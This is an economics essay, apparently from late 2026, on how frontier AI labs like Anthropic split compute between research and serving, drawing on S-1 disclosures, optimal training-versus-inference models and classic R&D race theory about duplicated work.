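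Customers have committed to far less in return. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic owes much of its compute bill even if they do. It has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, but at the end of September it had only $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Demand could also weaken. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

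Anthropic isn't close to running out of money. It must pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months from the end of September, and Sacra puts its cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion. Mowshowitz points out that the company has spent very little of what it has raised and had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

Anthropic expects about $452 billion of the commitments to come due before the end of 2030, or roughly $117 billion a year after the first 12 months. Its revenue in the third quarter was running at $68 billion a year. Revenue has to keep growing quickly for the company to afford the chips it has ordered, and some of that growth depends on models it hasn't yet trained.

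Lenders and suppliers carry part of the risk that a lab orders too much compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes about $15.2 billion of loans to build data centres that Anthropic will use. The lenders rely on long-term payments from Anthropic, and Google has agreed to give conditional support if Fluidstack, which rents the sites, stops paying. If Anthropic ordered too much, some of the losses would therefore fall on firms that sell it chips.

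### The price of buying too little

Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the change mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges it would have made about $1.4 billion, so the compute spending alone didn't cause the loss.

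Anthropic doesn't say how much extra it paid for the short-term compute. If the premium was 50%, the same chips would have cost $3.3 billion under a long contract, so Anthropic paid an extra $1.7 billion, or 10% of the quarter's revenue, because it hadn't ordered them earlier. A lab can survive that expense, but ordering too much could leave it with years of payments and too few customers, which helps explain why Amodei fears overbuying more than underbuying.

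Late buyers may also get worse chips. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis warned in April that Anthropic might have to settle for lower-quality compute because OpenAI was locking up the best supply.

### Renting chips from a rival

SpaceX competes with Anthropic and also supplies it with compute. They signed their first contract in May 2026, and by October further deals had raised the total to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Forlini. Rent under the first contract alone is $3.75 billion a quarter at the full rate. That rent may make up much of the $5 billion of short-term compute, if Anthropic counts the contract as short-term because it has a 90-day exit.

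The three-year contract schedules payments until May 2029, but either side can end it early. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, can therefore call the arrangement short-term and cancellable without contradicting the payment schedule, although *Musk Says Anthropic's SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term. The S-1 Disagrees* argues otherwise. SpaceX can take its chips back if Grok needs them, and Anthropic can stop paying if demand falls. But Anthropic could also lose a large part of its capacity much faster than it could replace it.

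A deal like this suggests that the chips are worth more to the company renting them than to their owner. Suppose an hour on a rack is worth $200 to SpaceX and $500 to Anthropic. Any rent between those amounts leaves both better off. If each hour rented also loses Grok $50 of business to a stronger Claude, SpaceX needs at least $250. SpaceX did rent out the chips, so it presumably expected to gain more from the rent than from using them for Grok, even after allowing for the effect of helping a competitor.

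That doesn't show how valuable Grok's research was. podcastalpha describes the deal as a way for SpaceX to earn money from stranded investment, which would mean many of the chips had no good use at the time. The rent also doesn't show what the chips were worth to society, since part of Anthropic's gain may be customers taken from OpenAI.

Anthropic has now committed about $121.3 billion to Google, another rival that rents it computing. Google's motives are even more mixed because, as an investor, it benefits from Anthropic's success. Anthropic warns investors that suppliers like Google could put their own needs first in a shortage. Anthropic has started to lease its own data centres, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. This makes it less dependent on rivals but adds to the bills it must pay regardless of demand.

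### How much is the next model worth to a lab?

When Anthropic turns customers away to keep chips in research, it gives up revenue now for a model that may earn more later. Rao said that serving customers supports revenue today, while developing models supports it perhaps six months from now. If an hour of compute would bring in $10 from customers, and the research has an even chance of leading nowhere, success must be worth at least $20 for the research to make financial sense. The same reasoning applies to the compute that staff use, which Rao defended because Claude helps to build its successors.

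To work out how much Anthropic values research, an outsider would need to know how often the company reaches its minimum and what the customers it turns away would have paid. Anthropic gives up little revenue when it does research on chips at night, or on chips that a capped subscriber would have used.

A lab's overall split of compute doesn't show whether one more chip would be more useful in research or in serving. A lab that spends most of its compute on research may still get the same return from an extra chip in either use, and a lab trying to earn as much as possible would move chips between the two until the returns were roughly equal. Rao said that if Anthropic suddenly received much more compute, it would probably divide it about the same way as now. That would make sense if extra chips were about equally useful in research and serving, but Rao was giving a quick answer to a hypothetical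 question.

Labs could also have quite different motives for these choices. A lab might protect its research compute because a better model would create a lot of new value, or because a rival's better model would otherwise take its existing customers. In the second case, turning away paying customers today could be right even if the new model earned no more than the old one, because revenue would fall without it.

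## What split would suit a single lab with no rivals?

A lab with no rivals would still train models, because better training reduces the compute needed to produce good answers. To provide answers of a given quality with the least total compute, it would use roughly as much to train each model as to run it over the model's lifetime. A fast-growing lab would still use more compute for research than for serving in any one year, because it would be training models for the larger customer base it expected later. A compute budget that favours research is therefore not by itself evidence of a race.

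### Two ways to get the same answer

A lab can train a model less and still get equally good answers by using more compute on each question.

Labs mostly move compute into training by training small models for longer. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, while running the model takes about two. Halving a model's parameters therefore halves the compute needed to run it, and the lab can make up for the lost quality by training on more text. Researchers call this overtraining because it goes past the Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives examples such as the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 286 per parameter. The 32-billion-parameter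 Olmo model was trained on about 172 per parameter.

Pruning also reduces the compute needed to run a model. The lab trains a model, deletes the parameters closest to zero, trains the rest again and repeats. If each round removes 20% of the remaining parameters, the model shrinks to a tenth of its size in about ten rounds, and the whole process takes about 4.5 times as much compute as training the model once.

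A lab can shift compute from training to serving by letting a model reason for longer or attempt a question several times. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of including at least one right answer, and 22 attempts have a 90% chance. Repeated attempts are most useful when a computer can check them, as it can with many programs and formal proofs. Without such a check, the lab may not know which answer to give the customer.

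### The cheapest split

Suppose a lab uses T units of compute to train a model and i units each time a customer uses it. If the lab expects N uses, its total compute is T + N·i. Suppose also that quality depends on T^a · i^b, where a and b measure how strongly quality responds to training compute and to compute per use. The lab wants to reach a given quality with the least total compute.

If the lab increases training by 1%, it can cut the compute for each use by about a/b percent without losing quality. The extra training costs 1% of T, and the lab saves a/b percent of N·i. It should keep moving compute into training as long as the saving is larger than the cost, and stop when they are equal:

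T = (a/b) × N·i, so T/(N·i) = a/b

The best ratio of training compute to total inference compute doesn't depend on the number of uses. With a = b, a lab that expects 100 times as many uses should put ten times as much compute into training and a tenth as much into each use. Its total inference compute is then also ten times as large, so the split stays even.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives the example of a lab that uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ operations) for training and 100 for inference. If using ten times as much compute for training lets the lab use a tenth as much for inference, it can use 10 zettaFLOP for each. Its total compute falls from 101 zettaFLOP to 20, and customers notice no difference.

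The best split can also favor training. Suppose half an order of magnitude more training, or about 3.2 times as much, saves one order of magnitude of inference. Then a is twice b, and the lab should use two thirds of its compute for training. If it starts with 150 zettaFLOP on each, it can increase training by 26%, cut inference by 37% and reduce the total from 300 to about 283. If it already has the two-thirds split, with 200 on training and 100 on inference, the same change raises the total to about 315.

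A lab doesn't lose much by missing the best split slightly. If doubling training compute lets a lab halve inference compute at the same quality, an even split uses the least compute in total. Using twice as much compute for training as for inference raises the total by 6%, four times as much raises it by 25%, and ten times as much raises it by 74%. Even without rivals, labs could therefore have quite different splits and use similar amounts of compute for the same quality.

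The rule applies to spending even if training compute and inference compute have different prices. If inference becomes cheaper, the lab should use more of it for each answer, but the best division of spending stays the same. This matters because hardware has been improving faster for some kinds of inference than for AI computing in general. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

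In an early comparison, the split between training and serving came out close to even. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models at the time trained on around 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token took about three times as much compute as generating one for a customer. One training run therefore took about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens. The comparison is rough because it ignores differences between models and all the compute used for experiments.

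### How much inference does extra training save?

In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated how far each method could shift compute between training and serving without changing performance. Their data are now old, and include AlphaCode, a 2022 programming model, and systems that play the board game Hex by searching through possible moves. The last column applies the formula above to their estimates.

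| Method | More training compute | Less compute per use | Training's share of the cheapest split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more text | 16 times | 5 times | 37% |
| Pruning, largest models tested | 5 times | 10 times | 59% |
| Less search in Hex, weak players | 10 times | 40 times | 62% |
| Less search in Hex, strong players | 40 times | 13 times | 41% |
| Fewer attempts, answers costly to check | 10 times | 28 times | 59% |
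| Fewer attempts, answers cheap to check | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | 67% |

These shares use the average exchange rate over each method's whole range, while a lab should use the rate for a small change from its current position. They still show that a very lopsided split is hard to justify. For the best split to give training ten times as much compute as inference, a 1% increase in training compute would have to save 10% of inference compute, and none of these methods saves nearly that much. The estimate for answers that are easy to check is the weakest, because Villalobos and Atkinson extended their curve over twice the range of the data.

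The savings from different methods don't always add up when a lab combines them. Overtraining and pruning both shrink the model, so a lab that has done one has less to gain from the other. In Hex, overtraining and search work in different ways, and their combined range was close to the sum of their separate ranges.

Roberts and colleagues more recently studied how to train a model that will make many attempts at each question. They used 106 models with up to 901 million parameters and compared those with equal training compute and equal compute for answering. On a test of predicting a missing word, the best model that followed the Chinchilla rule had 455 million parameters and enough answering compute for about two attempts. A model with 37 million parameters, trained on more than 3,000 tokens per parameter, had enough for about 27. The small model got at least one attempt right 50% of the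 time, compared with 27% for the larger one.

The overtrained models did better on all eight tests, although both kinds of model scored below 2% on some of them. They kept their lead after further training on three of the tests. The experiment counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, so it fits tasks where someone can recognise the right answer. Its largest model is tiny by current standards, and the forecasts for frontier-sized models are extrapolations. Roberts and colleagues show how to make good use of training and inference budgets that are set separately, but not how to divide a single budget between training and inference.

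Recent theory suggests that the exchange rate varies with the task. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified model in which a judge picks the best of several candidate answers. In this model, generating more candidates is better than training on more examples if the judge is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) finds that training can also make each additional attempt more productive. It is then best to put more compute into training until that effect levels off.

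### From lowest cost to highest profit

A lab that minimises cost treats the quality of its answers and the number of uses as fixed, while a lab that maximises profit chooses both. The profit-maximising lab might train a much better model, even though this raises its total costs, because customers will pay more for it.

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, study this choice for a lab with a monopoly. They assume that each potential customer has a minimum standard and won't pay for a model below it. As quality rises, the model meets more customers' standards and the lab can charge more per token. The price also has to fall as the lab sells more tokens:

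price = ω·f(q) − δ·t

Here q is quality, t is the number of tokens sold, and ω and δ are constants. The function f(q) = (1 − q^−γ)/γ determines how much customers value better models. When γ is −1, each one-unit increase in quality adds the same amount to the price. When γ is 0, the function becomes a logarithm, and each doubling of quality adds the same amount. When γ is positive, the price approaches a ceiling, so further improvements eventually add almost nothing to it.

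Hao and Merrill also assume that a model's quality depends on whichever is scarcer, its parameters or its training text. Extra text then doesn't improve a small model, so the lab never overtrains. This removes the main tradeoff behind the even split, and the lab trains more only because it can earn more from a better model.

The paper doesn't give a split between training and serving, but its equations imply one. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told the Dwarkesh Podcast that $10 spent on inference could bring in $50 of revenue. In Hao and Merrill's model, a monopolist charges halfway between its serving cost and the most that anyone would pay, which these numbers put at $90. With γ at −1, a 1% larger model trained on 1% more text raises that amount by about 0.3%, or 27 cents. The larger model costs 10 cents more to run, which leaves 17 cents for training. Training costs rise by 2%, because both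 the model and the text grow by 1%. The lab should therefore keep enlarging the model until 2% of its training bill is 17 cents, which means spending $8.50 on training for every $10 on serving.

The monopolist would spend $8.50 on training for every $10 on serving, close to an even split. It would spend less on training if γ were higher, because customers would value the improvement less. So the profit motive alone does little to explain why labs put most of their compute into research, at least when demand isn't growing.

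Dario Amodei described a similar balance on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. In his deliberately simple example, a company spends $50 billion on training and $50 billion on serving, takes in $150 billion and makes a $50 billion profit. Amodei argued that training has logarithmic returns, meaning that each percentage increase in compute adds about the same amount of quality. If every 1% increase in training were worth $500 million, for instance, the company should stop at $50 billion, where another 1% costs that much. Raising research from 50% to 70% of all compute would give research only 1.4 times as much compute, and Amodei suggested the money might be better spent on serving or hiring engineers.

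Hao and Merrill mainly ask how training should change over time. When chips become cheaper, their monopolist trains larger models on more text. If a dollar buys twice as much compute, training spending can rise by up to about 3.6 times with γ at −1, or double with γ at 0. But if the lab has run out of text, cheaper chips reduce its spending, because it can do the same training for less. With twice as much text, it would spend about four times as much.

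Hao and Merrill then compare the model with industry trends. Given recent improvements in chips and training methods, profit-maximising training spending could grow at most 7.6-fold a year if γ is −1 and 4.1-fold if γ is 0. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year. Hao and Merrill conclude that this is too fast to maximise profit unless γ is about −0.77 or lower, which would mean that customers value each improvement almost as much as the one before.

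That comparison seems to measure fivefold growth in operations against limits on growth in spending. A dollar buys about 1.37 times as many operations each year, so if operations grow fivefold, spending grows only about 3.6-fold, which is below both limits. This doesn't show that labs are maximising profit, because the limits are ceilings rather than predictions. The model also leaves out competition and the possibility that better AI models speed up research, either of which could make training more valuable.

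### Why a growing lab spends more on research

The even split applies to a model's whole lifetime. But in any one year, a lab serves customers with existing models while training their successors. If demand is growing, it is training for a bigger market than it currently serves.

Suppose a lab trains each model a year before customers use it, and its serving costs quadruple every year, from $1 billion this year to $4 billion next year and $16 billion the year after. To spend equally on training and serving each model, the lab must spend $4 billion on training this year and $16 billion next year. Its accounts therefore show four times as much spending on training as on serving every year, even though each model's costs are split evenly.

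More generally, if serving grows by a factor g each year and training comes L years earlier, the ratio of training to serving is (a/b) × g^L. The delay runs from the middle of the training spending to the middle of the serving spending. With an even trade, the ratios are:

| Delay | Serving grows threefold a year | Serving grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 to 1 (57% training) | 1.4 to 1 (59%) |
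| 6 months | 1.7 to 1 (63%) | 2 to 1 (67%) |
| 12 months | 3 to 1 (75%) | 4 to 1 (80%) |

These growth rates match those You found for total compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic. Serving could grow at a different rate, and a lab without rivals might grow more slowly, so the table illustrates the size of the effect and is not an estimate for any company. Fast growth in training compute is not new. Our World in Data reports that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010.

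Anthropic's finance chief said that model development supports revenue about six months ahead, so six months may be a realistic delay. With that delay and fourfold growth, research would take two thirds of compute. That fits the estimate that serving took less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026.

OpenAI fits less well. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025 yet split it roughly evenly between research and serving. Unexpected demand may be part of the reason, since Amodei said it leaves less compute for research when a lab has bought its compute in advance. But unexpected demand can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic was also short of compute in early 2026 and still used most of it for things other than serving.

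Growth also helps explain how a lab can lose money while every model makes a profit. Amodei gave the example of a model that costs $1 billion to train and then brings in $4 billion, with $1 billion of inference costs, for a profit of $2 billion. If the lab spends $10 billion training its next model in the year it earns that revenue, it loses $7 billion that year and spends ten times as much on training as on serving.

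If growth slows, this reason for favouring research weakens. When serving grows by only 20% a year, even a full year's delay gives a research-to-serving ratio of just 1.2 to 1. A lab that still spent four times as much on research as on serving would need another reason.

### Adding experiments

The formula has one term for training, T, but most research compute goes to experiments and other work outside the final training run. In 2024, according to Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent about $500 million on the final runs of models it released and roughly $1.8 billion on serving. OpenAI spent far less on training than the even split would suggest if T covers only final runs, and far more if T covers all research.

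Anthropic's final training runs also look small. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quotes a disclosure in Kaplan's article that most of Anthropic's recent frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and adds that this includes reinforcement learning. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, on chips like those in the earlier cost example, 10²⁶ operations cost about $225 million. Five such runs would cost about $1.1 billion, less than a fifth of the at least $5.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute other than serving in the first half of 2026. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so the true cost could be much higher. Some labs also train much larger models. The highest estimate in the Our World in Data chart is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

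One way to include experiments is to treat them as making the final run more efficient. Suppose 1% more compute for experiments improves the model as much as c% more compute for the final run. The cheapest division between experiments, the final run and inference is then:

experiments : final run : inference = a·c : a : b

If a and b are equal and c is 1, each of the three uses gets a third of the compute, so research takes two thirds even when demand isn't growing. With fourfold growth and a six-month delay, research takes 80%. A lab could therefore devote most of its compute to research even if it had no rivals.

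Nobody has measured c, however, so it is easy to choose a value that fits. If a lab were training only one model, c would have to be between about 3 and 9 to explain why final runs take only 10% to 23% of research spending. It's hard to believe that 1% more experiments would consistently improve a model as much as 9% more training compute. But a lab can reuse a better training method in all its later models, so it has reason to spend more on experiments than one model could justify.

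### When the trade runs out

Epoch AI thinks the even split is most likely to fail because labs can trade training compute for inference compute only within limits. A lab might already be using the smallest model that can do a job, trained as much as is useful, and still need a huge amount of compute for inference. More training would not reduce that amount. Extra inference can't always replace training either, because a model with no chance of solving a problem will still fail after a million attempts. In Hex, the trade also disappeared as the systems approached perfect play, where only one combination of training and search would work.

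A lab must also choose how much to train before it knows how much demand there will be. Suppose it plans for an even split and demand turns out to be four times as high. It spends four times as much on inference as on training, and its total bill is 25% higher than if it had predicted the demand and trained a more efficient model. If demand is only a quarter of the forecast, the lab spends four times as much on training as on inference, and again pays 25% more than necessary. An outsider who saw that spending could not tell whether the lab had overestimated demand or deliberately put research first.

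## Why does a race lead labs to repeat each other's work?

A lab that wins a race may take the whole prize, even if a rival would have made the same breakthrough a month later. In that case, society gains only by having the breakthrough a month sooner. Economists use the term "business stealing" for the part of a firm's gain that is merely taken from its rivals. Business stealing gives labs a reason to pay for duplication, which is work that repeats what another lab has done or is doing and adds little benefit for society.

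Economists developed most of the theory of research races between 1979 and 1987, often with patents in mind. They found that too many firms may enter a race, that each may go too fast, and that firms may choose projects that are too similar. Firms may also hide their failed approaches from each other, according to later work. How far this applies to AI depends mainly on how much of the prize the first lab can keep.

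### Too many entrants

Suppose a breakthrough would be worth 100 to society. Any lab can attempt it at a cost of 15, and each attempt succeeds half the time, independently of the others. If several labs succeed, one of them, picked at random, takes the whole prize.

The first attempt adds 50 to the expected benefit. The second adds 25, because it matters only when the first fails. The third adds 12.5, which is less than it costs, so two labs would be best. But each lab looks at its own expected winnings, which with n labs are:

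100 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) ÷ n

| Labs | Each lab's expected winnings | What the last lab adds for society | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 45.0 |
| 3 | 29.2 | 12.5 | 42.5 |
| 4 | 23.4 | 6.3 | 33.8 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 3.1 | 21.9 |
| 6 | 16.4 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| 7 | 14.2 | 0.8 | −5.8 |

Six labs enter. The sixth expects to win 16.4, so it makes sense for it to pay 15 to enter, but its entry raises the total expected benefit by only 1.6. The other 14.8 comes out of the expected winnings of the first five.

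If all the attempts succeed or fail together, perhaps because every lab uses the same method, extra labs add nothing, so one lab is best. Three labs still enter because each expects 16.7, and the net benefit falls from 35 to 5.

The number of entrants also depends on capture, the share of an innovation's total value that the innovator keeps as revenue. Customers usually keep some of the value. If the winner keeps only 45 of the 100, and the attempts are again independent, two labs enter, which is the best number. If the winner keeps only 35, one lab enters, and society would gain from a second. Low capture can therefore offset or outweigh business stealing, so showing that too many labs are in the AI race requires an estimate of how much value they capture.

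Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, found the same problem in ordinary markets where each firm must pay a set-up cost, as a frontier lab must pay for training. Too many firms enter if they all sell the same product for more than the cost of making another unit, and if each newcomer causes the existing firms to sell less. In one standard case, demand is a straight line and firms compete by choosing how much to produce. The number that enter, Nₑ, and the best number, N*, then satisfy:

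(Nₑ + 1)² = (N* + 1)³

Seven firms enter when three would be best, and twenty-six enter when eight would be best. The extra firms also push prices down, which offsets part of the loss, so having seven firms instead of three wastes only 7.8% of the most the market could be worth before set-up costs. Extra entry wastes more in the example with six labs, 36.6 out of 100, because the prize is fixed and customers gain nothing from having more labs to choose from.

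### Losers pay too

The six labs spend 90 in total, and at most one gets anything back. Economists call this an all-pay contest because the losers have already spent their money, unlike losing bidders in an ordinary auction.

Suppose two labs compete for a prize of 100 and whichever spends more wins. Neither can settle on a fixed amount, because a rival who expected 60 would spend 61. In equilibrium, each lab spends a random amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. A lab that spends 70 wins 70% of the time, so it breaks even on average. Each lab spends 50 on average, so their combined spending averages 100, the full value of the prize. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries proved in 1996 that this holds generally for equally matched contestants who know what the prize is worth to each other, as *Search Contests* (2026) recounts.

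Contestants spend less when one of them gets ahead early. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) studies contests with several rounds, where a lucky early win can turn an even race into a lopsided one. The contestants then always spend less in total than the prize is worth. AI labs also compete in rounds, and each release shows roughly who is ahead, so a lab that falls behind may ease off. SpaceX renting chips to Anthropic may be an example, unless SpaceX had more chips than it could use.

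An AI lab that loses a round loses less than a losing bidder in an all-pay auction. It can't recover the chip time, but it still has its chips, its staff's experience and a model that some customers will pay for.

### Too much speed

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, asked how much each firm spends once it is in the race. Each firm pays an amount x at the start, which buys it a certain chance h of making the breakthrough in any given year. The first to succeed takes a prize worth V on that day. If the rivals' combined chance is a, and the firm discounts future money at a rate r, its expected profit is:

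V × h ÷ (a + h + r) − x

If two labs race for a prize of 100 and each has a breakthrough rate of 0.5 a year, the first breakthrough takes a year on average. If one lab doubles its rate, the average wait falls to eight months. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that lab's expected winnings rise from 47.6 to 64.5, while the breakthrough's expected value to society rises only from 95.2 to 96.8. The lab would therefore pay up to 16.9 for a speed-up worth about 1.5 to society, because the rest of its gain comes out of its rival's expected winnings.

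Loury concluded that, for any given number of firms, each spends more than would be best for society. If small research efforts are inefficient, too many firms also enter the race. Loury also found that each firm spends less when it has more rivals, because its chance of winning is smaller, but the first breakthrough still comes sooner.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in a paper also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, reversed this last result by changing when firms pay. In their model, each firm pays a fixed cost at the start and then a running cost until someone wins. A firm with more rivals then spends more, partly because the race will end sooner and it will pay the running cost for less time. Loury's conclusions about too much spending and too many firms still hold.

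A lab that drops out of a race can use most of its chips to serve customers, so the real cost of research is the revenue the lab gives up each month. That is closer to Lee and Wilde's running cost than to Loury's payment at the start, although long chip contracts look like the latter. If so, more rivals would push each lab to put more of its compute into research.

In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), labs put a larger share of their compute into research as more labs compete. The share is 11% with two labs, 50% with three, and 95%, the most the model allows, with four. These numbers are only illustrative, because Gan chose the settings so that three labs would reach 50%. Labs limit their research because a catastrophe would wipe out their profits. If each new lab adds its own risk to the total, research shares can fall as labs join.

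Economists disagree more about whether racing firms take too many technical risks. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition can make research both too fast and too cautious. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, agreed about speed but found that, under fairly broad conditions, firms choose projects that are too risky. The theory therefore gives no firm reason to expect AI labs to take either too much or too little technical risk.

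### Projects that are too alike

Dasgupta and Maskin mainly wanted to explain why scientists so often make the same discovery independently. In their model, two firms each choose a research project, and unusual projects cost more. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the firm that produced it collects its full value. The firms choose projects that are more similar than is best for society. A firm that tried something different would make it more likely that one project works when the other fails, but part of that benefit would go to its rival.

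For example, suppose one lab is pursuing a method with a 50% chance of success and a prize of 100. A second lab can use the same method or, at the same cost, try a different one with a 30% chance. If it uses the same method, both labs succeed or both fail.

| Second lab's choice | Chance that either succeeds | First lab expects | Second lab expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same method | 50% | 25 | 25 |
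| Different method | 65% | 42.5 | 22.5 |

The second lab earns slightly more by copying, so it copies. This lowers the chance of a breakthrough by 15 percentage points. While the second lab is in the race, society would be better off if it tried a different method with any chance of working, because a second attempt with the same method adds nothing. But the lab switches only if the different method has at least a one-in-three chance of working.

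AI labs probably face a strong temptation to repeat each other's work, because a method that has already worked at one lab is a safer bet than an untried one, and a lab that falls behind can lose customers within weeks. Measurement, rather than theory, is needed to determine how similar the labs' projects are.

Parallel work is sometimes worthwhile. In the first example, a second independent attempt is worth 25 and costs 15. Dasgupta and Maskin also make this point, and they leave open whether competition leads to too much research spending overall. Although firms spend too much on speed, they may not spend enough on pursuing different approaches.

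### Dead ends that labs keep secret

Labs can also repeat each other's failures. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, studied two firms that both start on a risky line of research that could pay off well or be a dead end. A safer line pays less. Each firm can see when its rival succeeds, but not what the rival is working on or whether it has failed.

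When a firm discovers that a risky line of research is a dead end, it keeps the finding secret and moves to a safer line, where it gets a head start while its rival continues research that can't succeed. Secrecy can also lead a firm to abandon a risky line that would have worked, because seeing no one succeed makes it less confident. When this happens, the less productive firm gives up first.

A firm has a reason to hide a dead end from its rival only if the other, safer line of research is worth racing for. Otherwise, it loses nothing by telling. Even a small value is enough to make the firm prefer to keep quiet. AI labs nearly always have another idea to try, so this condition is easy to meet.

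AI labs could waste a lot by repeating each other's work, because most research compute goes to experiments and other work outside the final training run. Suppose six labs each spend $20 million to learn that a certain way of training doesn't work at scale. If the first lab had shared its result, the other five could have saved $100 million in total. The real waste may be smaller, because a second test can show that the method works with another lab's data or that the first lab made a mistake.

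Evidence from patents suggests that disclosure reduces duplication. The American Inventors Protection Act made it the default to publish US patent applications 18 months after filing. *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* finds that the law reduced duplication in the American and European patent systems. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2018), in *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers*, found that publication reduced the overlap between technologies and increased spillovers, which are benefits of one firm's research that others receive without paying. Frontier labs keep many of their training methods secret, so they benefit less from disclosure. However, patents describe inventions that work, so these studies don't show what would happen if firms published their failures.

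When a lab releases a model with a new ability, its rivals learn that the ability is achievable, even if the lab never explains how. This helps them catch up, but it also shows them which project to copy. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a history of the transistor by Braun and MacDonald, who thought that in 1947 perhaps 25 organisations could have built one merely from knowing that it was possible.

### Does the first AI lab take the whole prize?

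Evidence suggests that today's AI market is not winner-take-all. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models, and none has stayed clearly ahead for long. No patent stops a second lab from selling a model as good as the first lab's. In Loury's model the winner collects a reward forever, but an AI lab with the best model earns extra revenue only until someone releases a better one. The share of compute that goes to research doesn't show whether the market is winner-take-all, since a fast-growing lab with no rivals could also use most of its compute for research.

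Business stealing can also occur without a single winner. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that two AI firms both earn money throughout the race, and that each firm's profit rises as its own technology improves and falls as its rival's does. These assumptions are enough to give each firm a reason to keep up, and they describe the current market better than a patent race does.

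Gan treats winner-take-all as a matter of degree. Each month of lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize, relative to that rival, by a fixed factor. If the factor is 1, arriving early doesn't help and the winner is random. If it is very large, the first lab to arrive almost certainly wins. The table shows a lab's chance of winning when it is ahead of two equal rivals.

| Effect of each month of lead on the odds | Three months ahead | Twelve months ahead |
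|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% |
| Multiplied by 1.08 (Gan's value) | 39% | 55% |
| Doubled | 80% | More than 99% |

When leads are short, Gan's value makes the race much more like a lottery than a winner-take-all contest. But Gan chose that value to make the labs in the model put half of their compute into research, so it isn't evidence about the AI market.

The best argument that the prize will become winner-take-all is that AI is starting to speed up AI research. A lab with a better model can then improve faster than its rivals, even with the same number of chips. In Gan's scenario, it takes 18 months to go from a model that can automate the engineering side of AI research to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. By the end, research is ten times as fast for the same compute. The second half of the progress takes only about three months, so a lab three months behind would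 be just halfway when the leader finished.

A leader might use such a gap to win most customers, buy up the available chips and pull further ahead. It would also have a strong reason to defend its position. Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that a monopolist can sometimes profit by spending enough on research to keep potential competitors out. If AI developed this way, labs would be paying for today's training runs to qualify for one very valuable final contest, so even labs that lose money on every model might keep competing.

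The weak point in this argument is that the second lab still finishes only three months after the first. The gap in ability grows very large, but the gap in time stays the same unless the leader slows its rivals down. To take the whole prize, the leader would have to gain a lasting advantage in those three months, perhaps by signing long contracts for chips or making discoveries that others are legally barred from using. Otherwise, it would earn a lot of money from having better models for three months and then face competition again.

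Compute shortages also make it more likely that the race will have several winners. If the lab with the best model doesn't have enough chips to serve everyone, it may lose customers to rivals, a risk Anthropic ran when it limited use in April 2026. A leader that sold access to a model good at AI research would risk helping its rivals, but keeping the model to itself would mean giving up revenue it might need for chips.

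The evidence so far favors the view that the race is not winner-take-all, but it comes from a market in which AI has only begun to speed up research. Labs also act on what they expect to happen. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI companies believe winning the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) means deciding the fate of humanity, and that this belief drives up their research spending. If they do believe this, they will duplicate as much work as they would in a true winner-take-all race, even if the prize turns out to be shared.

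### Variety and lower prices

Some duplication may be worthwhile because rivalry gives customers more choice and lower prices. The theory supports much of this. Suppose that in the first example two successful labs undercut each other until neither makes a profit, instead of leaving the prize to chance. A lab then earns money only if it is the only one to succeed. A single lab expects to earn 50. With two labs, each expects 25, and with three, each expects 12.5. These amounts equal what the last lab to enter adds for society, so two labs enter and there is no excess entry.

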